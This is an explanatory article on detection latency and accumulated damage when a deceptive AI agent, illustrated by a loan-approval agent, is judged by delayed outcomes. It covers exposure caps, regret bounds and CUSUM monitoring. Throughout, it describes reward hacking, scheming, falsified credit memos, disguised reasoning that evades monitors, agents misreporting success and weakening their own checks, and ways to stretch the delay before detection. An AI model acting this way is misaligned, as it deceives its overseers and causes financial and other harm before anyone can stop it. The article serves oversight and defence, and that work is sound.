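# Detection Latency and Accumulated Damage When Deceptive AI Agents Are Judged by Delayed Outcomes

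## What goes wrong when a deceptive agent is judged by late results?

An AI agent is a program, now usually a language model with access to software tools, that carries out a task by taking actions such as approving a payment or changing code. Some actions can be judged within seconds, but others take weeks or months to judge, and the agent keeps acting in the meantime. If it is doing harm, the harm continues until somebody notices and stops it, and an agent that conceals what it is doing can delay detection. Two quantities describe the problem: detection latency, which is the time from the first harmful action to a correct alarm, and accumulated damage, which is the total damage done before the harm stops.

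In an invented example, a lender puts an AI agent in charge of small consumer loans, and the agent approves 200 a day. Defaults show up 90 days after approval. The lender wants to give the agent feedback sooner, so it rewards the agent for each first instalment that a borrower pays. Each day, 20 of the approved loans are bad. Those borrowers pay the first instalment, but each of their loans ends up costing the lender $500 more than an ordinary loan, which adds up to $10,000 for each day of approvals. The lender sees nothing wrong for the first three months.

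### From the harmful action to the stop

Between a bad approval and the end of bad approvals, several things have to happen in order, and each takes time.

| Stage | What happens at the lender | Name of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful action to measurable result | A bad loan runs for 90 days before the default shows | Outcome delay |
| Measurable result to correct alarm | Defaults pile up until they stand out from ordinary bad luck | Time to gather evidence |
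| Alarm to correct interpretation | Staff work out that the agent is the cause | First part of the response time |
| Interpretation to stop | The lender takes away the agent's authority to approve loans | Rest of the response time |

For a lender that relies on defaults to detect a problem, the detection latency is the sum of the first two rows. Adding the response time gives the exposure window, the period in which harm accumulates. Even a lender that recognised the first default as a result of the agent's deception, and switched the agent off within the hour, would have taken on 90 days of bad loans at $10,000 a day, or $900,000. No real lender could be that quick, because some borrowers default under any loan officer, so a few defaults on day 90 would seem normal.

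Interpretation has its own row because people still have to work out what caused an alarm. A rise in defaults could mean a recession, a fraud ring or a broken data feed. A lender that blames the economy might raise its interest rates and leave the agent running. Real responders face the same difficulty. In June 2026, a security tool alerted OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, to odd network activity by agents in one of the company's own tests. The staff on call traced the activity to the right test but still advised that the run did not need to stop.

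The lender's visible losses also keep rising for three months after the agent is stopped, because loans it approved in its last three months are still defaulting. Someone who reads those figures without the approval dates could easily conclude that the fix had failed.

### Judging results and judging steps

Everything so far assumes outcome monitoring, which judges an agent by the measured results of its actions. The alternative is process monitoring, which judges the agent by its actions, its tool calls (the commands it sends to other software) and its written reasoning, before anyone knows the results. At the lender, a process monitor could check on the day of the approval whether the agent had verified the applicant's income, or whether the figures in its credit memo matched the bank statements.

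Ought, a research organisation that wanted to build AI systems out of steps that people can understand, draws a similar contrast in its essay *The spectrum* (2022). Ought argues that we trust many things before seeing the result. Engineers had no earlier launches of the James Webb Space Telescope to go by, but they expected it to work because they understood its deployment plan and the modules it was built from. Another of the essay's examples, a business adviser, resembles the loan agent. Developers could train it on business returns, so that it favours decisions that look good in hindsight, or they could train it to imitate decisions that a human supervisor, with good tools and time to think, approves of in foresight. They could also combine the two by having people pick out the actions that look sensible beforehand and a statistical predictor of long-term results choose among them.

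Ought writes mainly about training a system, which is slightly different from monitoring one. A lender can read the agent's credit memos to raise an alarm or to hand out rewards. A reward changes the agent, while an alarm leaves it unchanged until somebody acts on it, so the two uses can have quite different effects even when the lender reads the same memos.

### What an early reward teaches

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many actions, a scoring rule scores each one, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring actions more likely. Anything the score does not reflect has no influence on what the model learns.

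The lender's score leaves out the default, so it never includes the $500. Suppose the agent, while exploring, sometimes approves slightly more money than a shaky applicant needs. The applicant can then pay the first instalment out of the loan. That approval earns the same reward as a sound one, and earns it more reliably than lending the same applicant only what they need, so training makes it more common. By the time the first of these loans defaults, training has reinforced the habit many times.

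The lender could fix this by giving the reward on day 90, but its agent would then get no feedback for the first three months, and all later feedback would be three months old. This is why developers use quicker measurements. The first instalment is an early indicator, a quick measurement that stands in for an outcome that arrives late. The indicator and the outcome can diverge even in simple settings. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained advice chatbots on ratings that simulated customers gave straight after the conversation, and satisfaction rose while the real value of the advice fell.

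Reward hacking means scoring well on the rewarded measure in a way its designers did not intend. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) writes that it happens because most rewarded measures are proxies, such as user ratings for helpful conversation or passing tests for working code. He also points out that successful cheating during training becomes more likely to recur, because training reinforces behavior that raises the score. OpenAI's training sometimes accidentally rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

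### Three agents with the same losses

Three very different agents could each produce twenty bad loans a day, and the lender could not tell from the default figures alone which one it had.

The agent might simply be mistaken. Suppose a large employer in the region is about to fail, and the agent has no access to any record of this. The agent approves the employer's workers, who pay their first instalments out of their wages and then lose their jobs. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call a harmful output a mistake when the system did not know it would have consequences the developer did not intend. Their example is an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance.

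The agent might instead be a reward hacker, the one that lends a little extra so that the first instalment arrives. A reward hacker need not hide anything. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of the reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. Thaman interprets this to mean that models often present the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. A loan agent might write "increase principal to secure first payment" in its notes, and anyone who read them would catch it. Other reward hackers do hide what they have done. Rogero also describes a review of real coding sessions by the research group Transluce, which found agents claiming success they had not achieved and weakening the checks on their own work.

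The third possibility is a schemer, an agent that deliberately hides misaligned aims from its overseers in order to pursue them later. For example, the loan agent might aim to control more of the lender's money. A growing book of apparently healthy loans would give it that control, so every day it would write a spotless credit memo for each of the 20 bad applicants. In the sense that matters for delay, a deceptive agent is any agent that conceals what it is doing. This includes the schemer and the reward hacker that hides its method, but not the agent that is merely wrong.

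Definitions of scheming differ. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of reported incidents, defines it as covert misalignment and calls open misalignment only "scheming-related". *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of stress tests for agents, requires both deliberate concealment and a long-term goal of self-protection or gaining power. A loan agent that pads its loans and falsifies its memos to collect its reward would count as scheming under the first definition because it is covertly misaligned, but under the second only if it also sought something like a larger budget.

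The line may be blurred in practice too. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical coding system whose developers reward it whenever a code change it proposes goes into use. It learns to take shortcuts where the human reviewers are unlikely to notice, which is ordinary reward hacking. The developers grow confident and give it more permissions and less oversight. It can then get changes into use by other means, such as planting a vulnerability that lets it deploy code later without review. The system never switches from one kind of agent to the other at any particular point. Shah and colleagues said in 2025 that they were most uncertain about the step in which training produces a long-range goal of the wrong sort, a step nobody had yet observed.

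That uncertainty is a good reason to use the word carefully. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on scheming with the attempts to teach apes sign language. Most of the ape researchers failed to rule out the simpler explanation that the animals signed more or less at random until they got what they wanted. A lender that finds 20 spotless memos should likewise ask whether the agent has only learned that memos written in that style get approved.

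But calling an agent honest requires caution too, because good behaviour is just as hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares a scheming model to a stock trader who breaks the law and covers his tracks. From outside, he looks as lawful as an honest trader, and more effective. The loan agent would look better than an honest loan officer on first instalments, possibly for the whole 90 days. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk about the same research, describes a similar problem with training. A model that behaves honestly after training against deception may be honest, trying to please whoever rates it, or faking until it has an opportunity to act otherwise.

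The remedy therefore depends on the diagnosis. A mistaken agent needs the missing information, while a reward hacker needs a different reward and probably retraining. Retraining may only teach a schemer to conceal better, so the sensible first move is to take away its access. A lender that mistakes a schemer for a mistaken agent will send it better data and keep using it.

### What remains in dispute

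If the agent does the same amount of damage each day, total harm grows in proportion to the delay, so if defaults took 180 days to show, the lender would lose twice as much before the first one. The coding scenario gives a reason to doubt that daily damage will stay constant, because good early numbers bring the agent more authority. A lender that has seen three months of excellent first instalments may well let the agent approve 400 loans a day, at the time when it knows least about how the first 200 turned out. A fixed cap on lending until real outcomes arrive would prevent this increase, but it would not stop a deceptive agent from lengthening the delay itself, for instance by refinancing a loan just before it defaults.

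People also disagree about when detection comes too late to be of use. The hard case is an irreversible action, whose effects nobody can practically undo, however soon it is found. Deleting the only copy of a file is irreversible in this sense, while making a bad loan mostly isn't, since the lender can pursue the borrower or sell the debt. *Scheming in the wild* reports that coding agents got around guardrails against deletion and destroyed important files, and it raises concern about similar behaviour in military systems or critical infrastructure. Once a file is lost, an alarm after one minute is no more useful than an alarm after a month, except for protecting the files that remain. It is much less clear how many of an agent's actions are irreversible, or whether a series of individually reversible steps can add up to something that isn't reversible.

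The last dispute is whether watching the process solves the problem. Ought argues that overseers who judge an agent's steps need not wait for outcomes and run no risk that the agent will game how those outcomes are measured. But OpenAI says that reading a model's reasoning works only if training has put no pressure on that reasoning, and Rogero reports that models can learn to disguise their reasoning and keep cheating when developers build the monitor into the reward. Shah and colleagues concede that, even without deception, an overseer who knew everything the system knew would still miss harm that the system did not foresee. The loan agent that never heard about the failing employer is an example. Its memos are honest and its steps are sound, so the problem will become visible only when borrowers default.

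## How much damage fits into a feedback delay?

If an agent does harm at a steady rate, the total is that rate multiplied by the length of the exposure window:

damage = damage rate × (outcome delay + time to gather evidence + response time)

The loan agent costs the lender $10,000 a day, and its outcome delay is 90 days. Suppose the lender then needs 10 days of defaults to be confident that something is wrong (a figure that depends on how noisy the defaults are), and 5 more to trace the problem to the agent and withdraw its authority. The window is 105 days, so the damage is $1.05 million. At 200 loans a day, the agent approves 18,000 loans before the lender has a full result for any of them.

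Each day the lender cuts from the window saves $10,000, whichever stage it comes from. Responding in one day instead of five would save only $40,000, because the wait for defaults takes up most of the window.

In faster systems, the damage rate matters more than the delay. On August 1, 2012, a faulty order router at the US trading firm Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders into the stock market in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2013), the firm eventually lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million per minute of faulty trading. The loan agent would need 126 years to lose as much. Knight's failure was an accident and involved no deception. It also involved hardly any outcome delay, because an internal system had sent staff 97 emails identifying an error before the market opened. Knight had not designed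 those emails as alerts and did not act on them that day.

### More copies and faster growth

Developers can easily duplicate a software agent. Ten copies of the loan agent, each approving 200 loans a day with the same fault, would do $100,000 of damage a day. Total damage would rise slightly less than tenfold, because a lender that pools the copies' results would collect 2,000 results in one day instead of ten. This would shorten the window from 105 days to 96 and reduce the damage from $10.5 million to $9.6 million. The 90-day delay would remain, because approving more loans does not make any loan default sooner.

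Stopping ten copies may also take longer than stopping one. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers who rely on retraining a deployed model need an effective process for updating all its copies. If the lender stops nine copies and overlooks the tenth, it keeps losing $10,000 a day.

Growth increases the total damage much more. Suppose the first instalments look good, so the lender lets the agent's volume double every 30 days, and the daily damage doubles with it. If the damage rate starts at r and grows continuously at a rate g, the total over a window W is r(e^(gW) − 1)/g. At this growth rate, with r at $10,000 a day, the damage over 105 days is about $4.5 million.

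| | 105-day window | 210-day window | Last 5 days of the 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady damage | $1.05 million | $2.1 million | $50,000 |
| Damage doubling every 30 days | $4.5 million | $55 million | $534,000 |

Few lenders could find enough applicants to keep doubling for 210 days. But even over 105 days, growth makes a slow response about ten times as expensive, because the response comes at the end of the window, when the agent is doing the most damage.

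### The worst case before retraining

All these figures use an average loss of $50 per approved loan ($10,000 a day over 200 loans), but a deceptive agent may cause losses far from that average. In 2021 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend), proposed a definition of "low stakes" that uses the worst case instead. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions, and care only about its average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

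The formal version needs three symbols:

- T is the total number of decisions the system makes.
- ρ (rho) is the most that any single decision can matter. It is an upper limit on the difference in expected value between two possible outputs at one step, assuming that the system behaves well at every later step.
- k is the latency. Developers can train the system on everything up to decision t before it makes decision t + k, so k is the number of decisions that pass before a lesson takes effect.

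Multiplying the last two gives ρk, the most damage the system can do before retraining. Christiano's goal is for the system's total value to fall short of what an aligned system would have achieved by at most a constant multiple of ρk√T, written O(ρk√T). This shortfall is called regret. Because the bound grows with √T, four times as many decisions only doubles the permitted regret, so the permitted regret per decision shrinks over time.

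This bound is of little use when ρk is large. The loss from T decisions cannot exceed ρT, so the bound adds information only once ρk√T is smaller than ρT, which requires T to exceed k². With k at 18,000, and ignoring the constant, the lender would have to make 324 million loans first, which would take more than 4,400 years at 200 a day.

If each loan is for $5,000 and the borrower might repay nothing, ρ is $5,000 and ρk is $90 million. At the average damage of $50 per loan, the same 18,000 loans lose $900,000, a hundredth of that. The $90 million is a very pessimistic ceiling, since even the bad borrowers in the example pay their first instalment, but the lender learns the average only afterwards. Buhl and colleagues face the same problem in their argument for the safety of an AI research agent. They have no good way to tell where their training signal fails or what the resulting errors would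 do, so they assume that every error has the worst possible outcome. They also say that a central part of their argument fails when a few errors can cause great harm, as is usual with irreversible steps.

Christiano's argument first assumes that developers can compute the value of each decision exactly, so the latency k depends only on how fast they can retrain. A lender that could value every loan correctly on the day of approval, and retrained its agent every night, would have a k of 200 and a ρk of $1 million. Christiano concedes that nobody can hope to compute these values exactly, because the best decision may depend on facts that developers get no feedback on for years. He therefore asks only that the system do as well as an aligned one in subjective expectation, meaning on the best estimate available at the time. A lender with no trustworthy estimate has to wait for the defaults, so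 its k is again 18,000.

The standard proof of a √T bound also doesn't apply to neural networks, because it requires a convex loss function, roughly one shaped like a single bowl, and theirs are not convex. Christiano expects a similar bound to hold for them anyway, but his argument is heuristic.

### What delay costs someone who is learning

Bounds of this kind come from online learning, the theory of making repeated decisions while learning from the results. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) shows how these bounds change when results arrive late. Here, the learner is the lender. For each application, it can let the agent decide or pass the file to a human loan officer, and it sees the result 90 days later. Its regret is the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned by always making whichever choice was better overall.

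The effect of delay depends on how the results arise. In a stochastic problem, each choice has a fixed distribution of results, as it would if the agent were mistaken at a constant rate. Joulani and colleagues show that delay then adds a limited amount to the regret, because the learner can repeat a poor choice only until the pending results arrive. The added regret is at most the average loss from the poor choice multiplied by the largest number of its results pending at once. For the lender this is $50 × 18,000 = $900,000, the same figure the damage formula gives for the 90 days. With a fixed delay, the lender pays this once, however many years it stays in business.

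In an adversarial problem, the results can follow any sequence at all, so last month's defaults may be no guide to this month's. The method in the paper is to run many copies of the learning procedure, each of which makes one decision and then waits for its result before making another. With G results outstanding, the learner needs G + 1 copies, and each copy learns from only a small share of the n decisions. If a procedure without delay has regret proportional to √n, as many do, the total becomes

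(G + 1) × √(n / (G + 1)) = √(G + 1) × √n

Delay has multiplied the regret by √(G + 1), which is about 134 for 18,000 outstanding loans.

In 2013, Joulani and colleagues could prove that these penalties were unavoidable only where the learner also finds out how its other options would have turned out. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki et al., 2025) gives a single algorithm that matches the known lower bounds in both the adversarial and stochastic settings, up to logarithmic factors. Its adversarial regret is √(KT) + √D, where K is the number of options and D is the sum of all the delays. Delay now has a separate term, but D rises with every new loan, so the regret from delay keeps growing for as long as the lender keeps lending. In the stochastic setting, the regret from delay still levels off, and the algorithm reduces it by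 spreading decisions evenly over the options it has not yet ruled out. A lender that sent half its applications to human officers while it waited would have only half as many of the agent's loans awaiting an outcome, and would lose about $450,000 instead of $900,000.

The contrast between the two settings holds for only some kinds of decision. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (2026) also has delay as an added term, for problems where an option's average result is a linear function of its features. But *Lipschitz Bandits with Arbitrary Feedback Delays* (2026) covers choices along a continuous scale, such as how much to lend, where the penalties in the two settings are of nearly the same order.

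A deceptive agent can be worse than the adversary in most of these theorems. Schlisselberg and colleagues assume an oblivious adversary, one who fixes the whole sequence of losses in advance. An agent that notices which files the lender audits and changes its behaviour in response is adaptive. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, show why ordinary regret is a poor measure against such an agent. In their example, the adversary inflicts the maximum loss in every later round if the player opens with a particular move. A player who makes that move has zero ordinary regret, because every option is equally bad from the second round on, even though a different first move would have avoided all the losses.

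Arora and colleagues define policy regret, which compares the player's losses with those it would have suffered had it followed another policy from the start. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, against an adaptive adversary with unlimited memory. If the adversary remembers only a fixed number of recent rounds, growth of order T^(2/3) is possible, and *Bounded Memory Adversarial Bandits with Composite Anonymous Delayed Feedback* (2022) reports the same rate when feedback is delayed. These T^(2/3) results do not cover a loan agent that can read the lender's old audit files, because its memory is not limited to recent rounds.

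In financial crime, investigators usually take weeks to months to confirm that a transaction was illicit. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (Ni, Zheng and Birge, 2026) models money launderers who see which transactions a regulator freezes and respond by splitting transfers or switching routes. In the model, the launderers adapt before confirmation arrives, so a confirmed case may involve a method they have already dropped.

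Delay can sometimes help the overseer, however. An agent may accept a worse result today to mislead the learner and gain from it later. In *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022), the learner deliberately reacts slowly, which delays that gain. If the agent values each round's payoff at γ times the previous round's, and the learner waits D rounds before using what it sees, the agent will give up at most γ^D/(1 − γ) in any round to mislead it. Payoffs in this model run from 0 to 1. With γ at 0.9 and a delay of 90 rounds, the limit is below 0.001, so misleading the learner is hardly worthwhile. With γ at 0.99 and the same delay, the limit is about 40, which is more than any round's payoff and so rules out nothing. The method therefore works best against impatient agents, but a scheming agent may be very patient. Waiting also makes the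 learner learn more slowly.

### Turning the formula into a limit

A lender that cannot shorten the 90 days can still limit how much it has at risk while it waits. If it is willing to lose $200,000 and expects an average loss of $50 per loan, it can allow the agent 4,000 loans in flight at a time. A loan counts as in flight for the full 105 days, until the lender has had time to see the result and act on it. This limits the agent to an average of about 38 loans a day instead of 200.

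Even 38 loans a day may be too many, because a lender that makes fewer loans also gathers evidence more slowly. If it needs 2,000 results to be confident, collecting them at that pace will take about 53 days instead of 10, and the damage will reach about $280,000. To keep the damage within $200,000, the agent could approve only 21 loans a day. At any pace, the agent approves another 2,000 loans while the lender collects its 2,000 results, and those loans alone cause half the damage the lender can tolerate.

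The limit costs the lender business. At 38 loans a day, the lender turns away about 17,000 applicants over the 105 days, or $85 million of lending at $5,000 each. If an ordinary loan earns $20 after costs, the lender gives up $340,000 to prevent $850,000 of damage that will occur only if the agent is harmful. With those figures, the limit is worth its cost only if the lender thinks the chance of a harmful agent is above 40%.

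With the worst-case loss of $5,000 per loan, the same limit is worth having at a chance of just 0.4%. But capping the worst case at $200,000 would allow only 40 loans with unknown outcomes at a time, or one new loan every two or three days, and the agent might not be worth using at that pace. The lender could keep most of the business by passing the remaining applications to human loan officers, but would have to pay their wages.

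US stockbrokers already work under limits of this kind. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires firms with direct access to the market to "systematically limit the financial exposure" that this access creates, partly by blocking orders that would exceed a pre-set total. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) let the firm choose the dollar amount, but the firm should be prepared to justify its choice and show how it checks that the amount is still appropriate. The firm must also prevent its customers from controlling its financial limits, and must coordinate separate control systems if it trades in several places. Both requirements make sense for AI agents too, because a cap does nothing if the loan agent can raise it, and ten copies with a separate cap of 4,000 each could have 40,000 loans awaiting outcomes at once.

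Buhl and colleagues propose a comparable limit for their research agent. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a paper. The developers then reset the datacentre, which limits how many coordinated actions the agent can take.

A limit also has to be enforced by software that can stop the next action. Knight Capital had set firm-wide capital thresholds before its router failed. The SEC found that its controls could not block orders that exceeded those thresholds, and that Knight had not linked the account receiving the trades to its automated checks on total exposure.

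## How soon can noisy results reveal that something is wrong?

The damage formula includes the time needed to gather evidence, and so far the lender has assumed that 10 days of defaults are enough. Whether they are depends on how much defaults vary when nothing is wrong. Suppose that, on average, six of the 200 loans approved on an ordinary day later default, and that each default costs about $4,000. By chance, some days produce three defaults and others ten, so a day's total loss is typically about $10,000 above or below average. An agent that does $10,000 of damage a day adds the equivalent of two or three defaults to the usual six, which is too few to detect reliably from one day's figures.

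Statisticians call the lender's task quickest change detection. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) describes an observer who watches a series of random measurements whose statistical behaviour changes at an unknown moment, and who wants to declare the change as soon as possible. In one example, the average of a series rises by a tenth of the noise after the 500th measurement. The rise is invisible in a plot, and the paper's detection procedure takes about 500 more measurements to find it. For the lender, a rise of that relative size would mean $1,000 of damage a day.

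A monitor needs a limit on false alarms, because an observer who raised the alarm every day would detect every change at once, but the alarms would be uninformative. The usual measure is the false-alarm interval, γ, which is the average time between alarms when nothing is wrong. This γ is not the discount factor from the last section. Suppose the lender chooses an interval of 1,000 days, because every alarm means suspending the agent and paying people to investigate.

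The simplest monitor checks each day separately. Walter Shewhart's control chart, one of the earliest methods, raises an alarm when a single measurement falls outside fixed limits. To get one false alarm in 1,000 days, the lender would have to set its limit about $31,000 above the normal daily loss. A harmful agent adding $10,000 a day would push losses past that limit on fewer than 2% of days, so the chart would take about 55 days to raise an alarm. It is slow because it doesn't combine evidence from different days. Ten days in a row at $15,000 above normal would be very strong evidence that something is wrong, but the chart would raise no alarm because each day is below the limit.

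### Adding up the evidence

In 1954, E. S. Page proposed a method that remembers earlier days. It is called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, and it keeps a running total of the evidence that something has changed. The lender would use it like this:

1. Describe two possibilities in advance. In the first, daily losses vary around their normal average. In the second, they vary by the same amount around an average that is $10,000 higher.
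2. When a day's results arrive, work out how likely they are under each possibility, and divide the second likelihood by the first. The natural logarithm of this ratio is the day's score.
3. Add the score to the running total. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise the alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

If the noise follows a bell curve, the score in this case is just the day's excess loss divided by $10,000, minus one half. A day with losses $14,000 above normal scores 0.9, which means that such a day is about two and a half times as likely with the harmful agent as without it. Six invented days would look like this:

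| Day | Loss compared with normal | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6,000 below | −1.1 | 0 |
| 2 | $9,000 above | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | $12,000 below | −1.7 | 0 |
| 4 | $14,000 above | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | $7,000 above | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 6 | $21,000 above | 1.6 | 2.7 |

While the agent is healthy, the average score is −0.5, so the total keeps returning to zero. Once the agent starts doing $10,000 of damage a day, the average score is +0.5 and the total tends to climb. The reset in step 3 makes the method quick. Without it, the total would fall to about 365 points below zero over two healthy years, and the harmful agent would have to run for another two years to bring it back to zero.

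The threshold sets the average time between false alarms. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) gives the rule that a threshold of log γ is always high enough to keep this average at or above γ. For 1,000 days, log γ is 6.9.

### Lorden's limit

Page designed CUSUM to be practical and did not prove that it was the best possible method. Gary Lorden, a mathematician at Caltech, gave the first proof of that kind. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) reports that much of his early work on the subject grew out of collaborations with researchers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

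Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, judges a monitor by its largest average delay across every possible time of change and every possible history of results before it. The criterion is pessimistic because the delay depends on both the timing and the history, and the monitor's owner controls neither. For CUSUM, the worst history leaves the running total at zero just as the harm begins. If the total happened to be 2.7 at that point, the alarm would come sooner.

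Lorden showed that as γ becomes very large, the shortest delay that any monitor can achieve under this criterion approaches

log γ ÷ D

and that CUSUM achieves it. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data can tell two possibilities apart. It is the average score of one measurement after the change, in the sense of step 2 above. The formula then has a natural reading, which Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, spells out: each measurement supplies D units of evidence on average, and the limit on false alarms requires log γ units before the monitor may stop.

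For bell-shaped noise, D is half the square of the ratio of harm to noise. At $10,000 of damage a day, D is 0.5, so Lorden's limit is 6.9 ÷ 0.5, or about 14 days. Because the ratio is squared, a harm one tenth as large provides a hundredth of the evidence per day, so the limit at $1,000 a day is 1,382 days.

That second figure can't be right as a minimum. A lender that ignored its results and declared an alarm every 1,000 days would have the required false-alarm interval and would never wait longer than 1,000 days. Lorden's result describes the limit in which γ grows indefinitely while the size of the change stays fixed. For a change as faint as $1,000 a day, a γ of 1,000 days is far too small for the formula to apply.

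Where the limit does apply, a real monitor may still be far slower. Itkin, an independent researcher, tested monitors that read a language model's output one token (roughly a word or part of a word) at a time to detect when it starts making things up. With a false alarm every 100 tokens, Lorden's limit was about 1.3 tokens. The best monitors took 11 to 13 tokens on the cases they caught, but they caught fewer than a third. Counting the missed cases as well, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens. Itkin attributes much of the gap to the score, which captured less than a quarter of the evidence in the measurements, based on his estimate of D. A lender whose scoring rule fits its loans badly would be slower to detect a problem for the same reason.

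### How long harm of different sizes lasts

For faint changes, the lender needs formulas that do not rely on γ being huge. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, use a pair that is exact when the measurements arrive continuously and the noise is Brownian motion, a kind of continuous random wandering. They write μ for the harm divided by the noise, and h for the CUSUM threshold:

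false-alarm interval γ = (2/μ²) × (e^h − h − 1)

average time to detect = (2/μ²) × (e^(−h) + h − 1)

The lender knows γ, so it solves the first equation for h and puts the answer into the second. With $10,000 of damage a day and $10,000 of daily noise, μ is 1. The first equation becomes e^h − h − 1 = 500, which gives a threshold of 6.23. The second then gives 2 × (0.002 + 5.23), or about 10.5 days. So the lender's assumption of 10 days was about right for an agent this harmful, if the lender accepts a false alarm every 1,000 days.

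Smaller harms take much longer to detect. The table uses the same noise and false-alarm interval throughout and leaves out the response time.

| Damage per day | Threshold h | Average time to detect | Total damage with no outcome delay | Total damage with a 90-day outcome delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 6.23 | 10.5 days | $105,000 | $1.0 million |
| $1,000 | 2.09 | 243 days | $243,000 | $333,000 |
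| $300 | 0.82 | 578 days | $173,000 | $200,000 |

If results arrived immediately, the agent that does $1,000 of damage a day would cost the lender the most. It does a tenth of the first agent's daily damage but goes undetected 23 times as long. The $300 agent lasts even longer but costs less, because false alarms limit how long any agent can last. The monitor raises one every 1,000 days on average, so even an agent that does almost no damage will eventually set it off.

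The 90-day wait for defaults reverses the order of the agents' costs. It adds $900,000 to the cost of the first agent, but only $90,000 and $27,000 to the costs of the second and third. The first agent becomes more expensive than the second once the delay passes about 15 days. A long delay therefore shifts the lender's greatest risk from a small, steady harm to a large, fast one.

Better statistics could remove at most 10.5 of the 100.5 days it takes to detect the fast harm, so the lender should look for a quicker measurement or limit the number of loans awaiting results. For the $1,000 harm, reducing the noise would help most. If the lender could halve it, for instance by predicting each applicant's ordinary risk and counting only the losses beyond the prediction, the time to detect would fall from 243 days to 111.

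The lender reads its results once a day, but the formulas assume continuous readings. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, explain that no such exact formulas exist for separate measurements, because the running total can jump past the threshold instead of landing exactly on it. They prove that this overshoot becomes negligible as the change becomes small compared with the noise. The $1,000 and $300 rows should therefore be accurate for daily readings, while the $10,000 row is more approximate.

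### A loss to budget for

Both papers by Ramtin and colleagues ask how much damage an adversary could do before the alarm if it knew the monitor's false-alarm interval. The lender can treat the answer as the largest average loss it should expect from a steady harm of any size. That loss grows in proportion to √γ. Combining the two formulas gives the multiple as well:

largest average loss ≈ 0.77 × daily noise × √γ

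For the lender this is 0.77 × $10,000 × 31.6, or about $243,000 before any outcome delay. The $1,000 row of the table is almost exactly this worst case. The 2026 paper finds the same √γ growth for separate measurements, with both bell-shaped noise and the more lopsided exponential noise.

A lender that wants fewer false alarms should therefore consider the worst-case loss as well as the detection delay. Raising γ from 1,000 to 4,000 days adds less than three days to the detection of the $10,000 harm, at a cost of about $28,000, because the delay in Lorden's formula grows only with the logarithm of γ. But it also doubles the worst-case loss from $243,000 to $486,000.

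The lender can also accept more frequent false alarms to reduce its worst-case loss. Lowering γ from 1,000 days to 250 halves that loss, to about $121,500. If each false alarm costs $20,000 in staff time and lost business, the yearly cost of false alarms rises from $7,300 to $29,200. The extra $21,900 is worth paying if the lender thinks a harm near the worst size has more than about an 18% chance of starting each year.

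The budget is an average, so an unlucky lender will lose more. For very small harms, an alarm is weak evidence. The monitor takes 578 days to react to the $300 agent and raises a false alarm every 1,000 days, so an alarm on any given day is less than twice as likely with the harmful agent as with a healthy one. Investigators who find nothing after such an alarm have no good way to tell whether the alarm was false or they missed the harm.

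### If the harm is not the expected size

The lender has to choose the size of the change before running CUSUM, because step 2 compares the normal losses with one particular alternative. But the lender cannot know this size in advance, and *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM statistics* (2021) warns that a poor choice can make CUSUM much worse at detecting a change.

In the same Brownian model, suppose the lender tunes its monitor to detect $10,000 of damage a day, but the agent does $1,000. The average daily score is then −0.4, close to the −0.5 of a healthy agent, so the total reaches the threshold only through a run of unusually bad results. This takes 437 days on average, compared with 243 for a monitor tuned to $1,000 a day. The opposite mistake is less serious. A monitor tuned to $1,000 a day takes about 21 days to detect damage of $10,000 a day, compared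 with 10.5 for one tuned to the right amount.

The mistake also affects the budget, because the $243,000 figure was calculated for a monitor prepared for exactly the harm that occurs. If the lender prepares for $10,000 a day, its largest average loss is about $450,000. If it prepares for about $1,000 a day, the average loss stays at or below roughly $243,000 for a steady harm of any size. So a lender that gets quick results but doesn't know what harm to expect should prepare for the size at which the budget is largest. A lender that waits 90 days for results has a reason to prepare for a larger harm, because those 11 extra days of the fast harm cost it another $110,000.

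The lender can also avoid choosing a single size of change. Lorden suggested running the test simultaneously for every change above some minimum size and using the highest total. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) covers the case where the lender knows only a range of possibilities for both the normal and the harmful losses. It builds the CUSUM score from the least favourable pair in that range. This monitor is slower than one built for the true pair, but the paper gives an upper limit on the extra delay.

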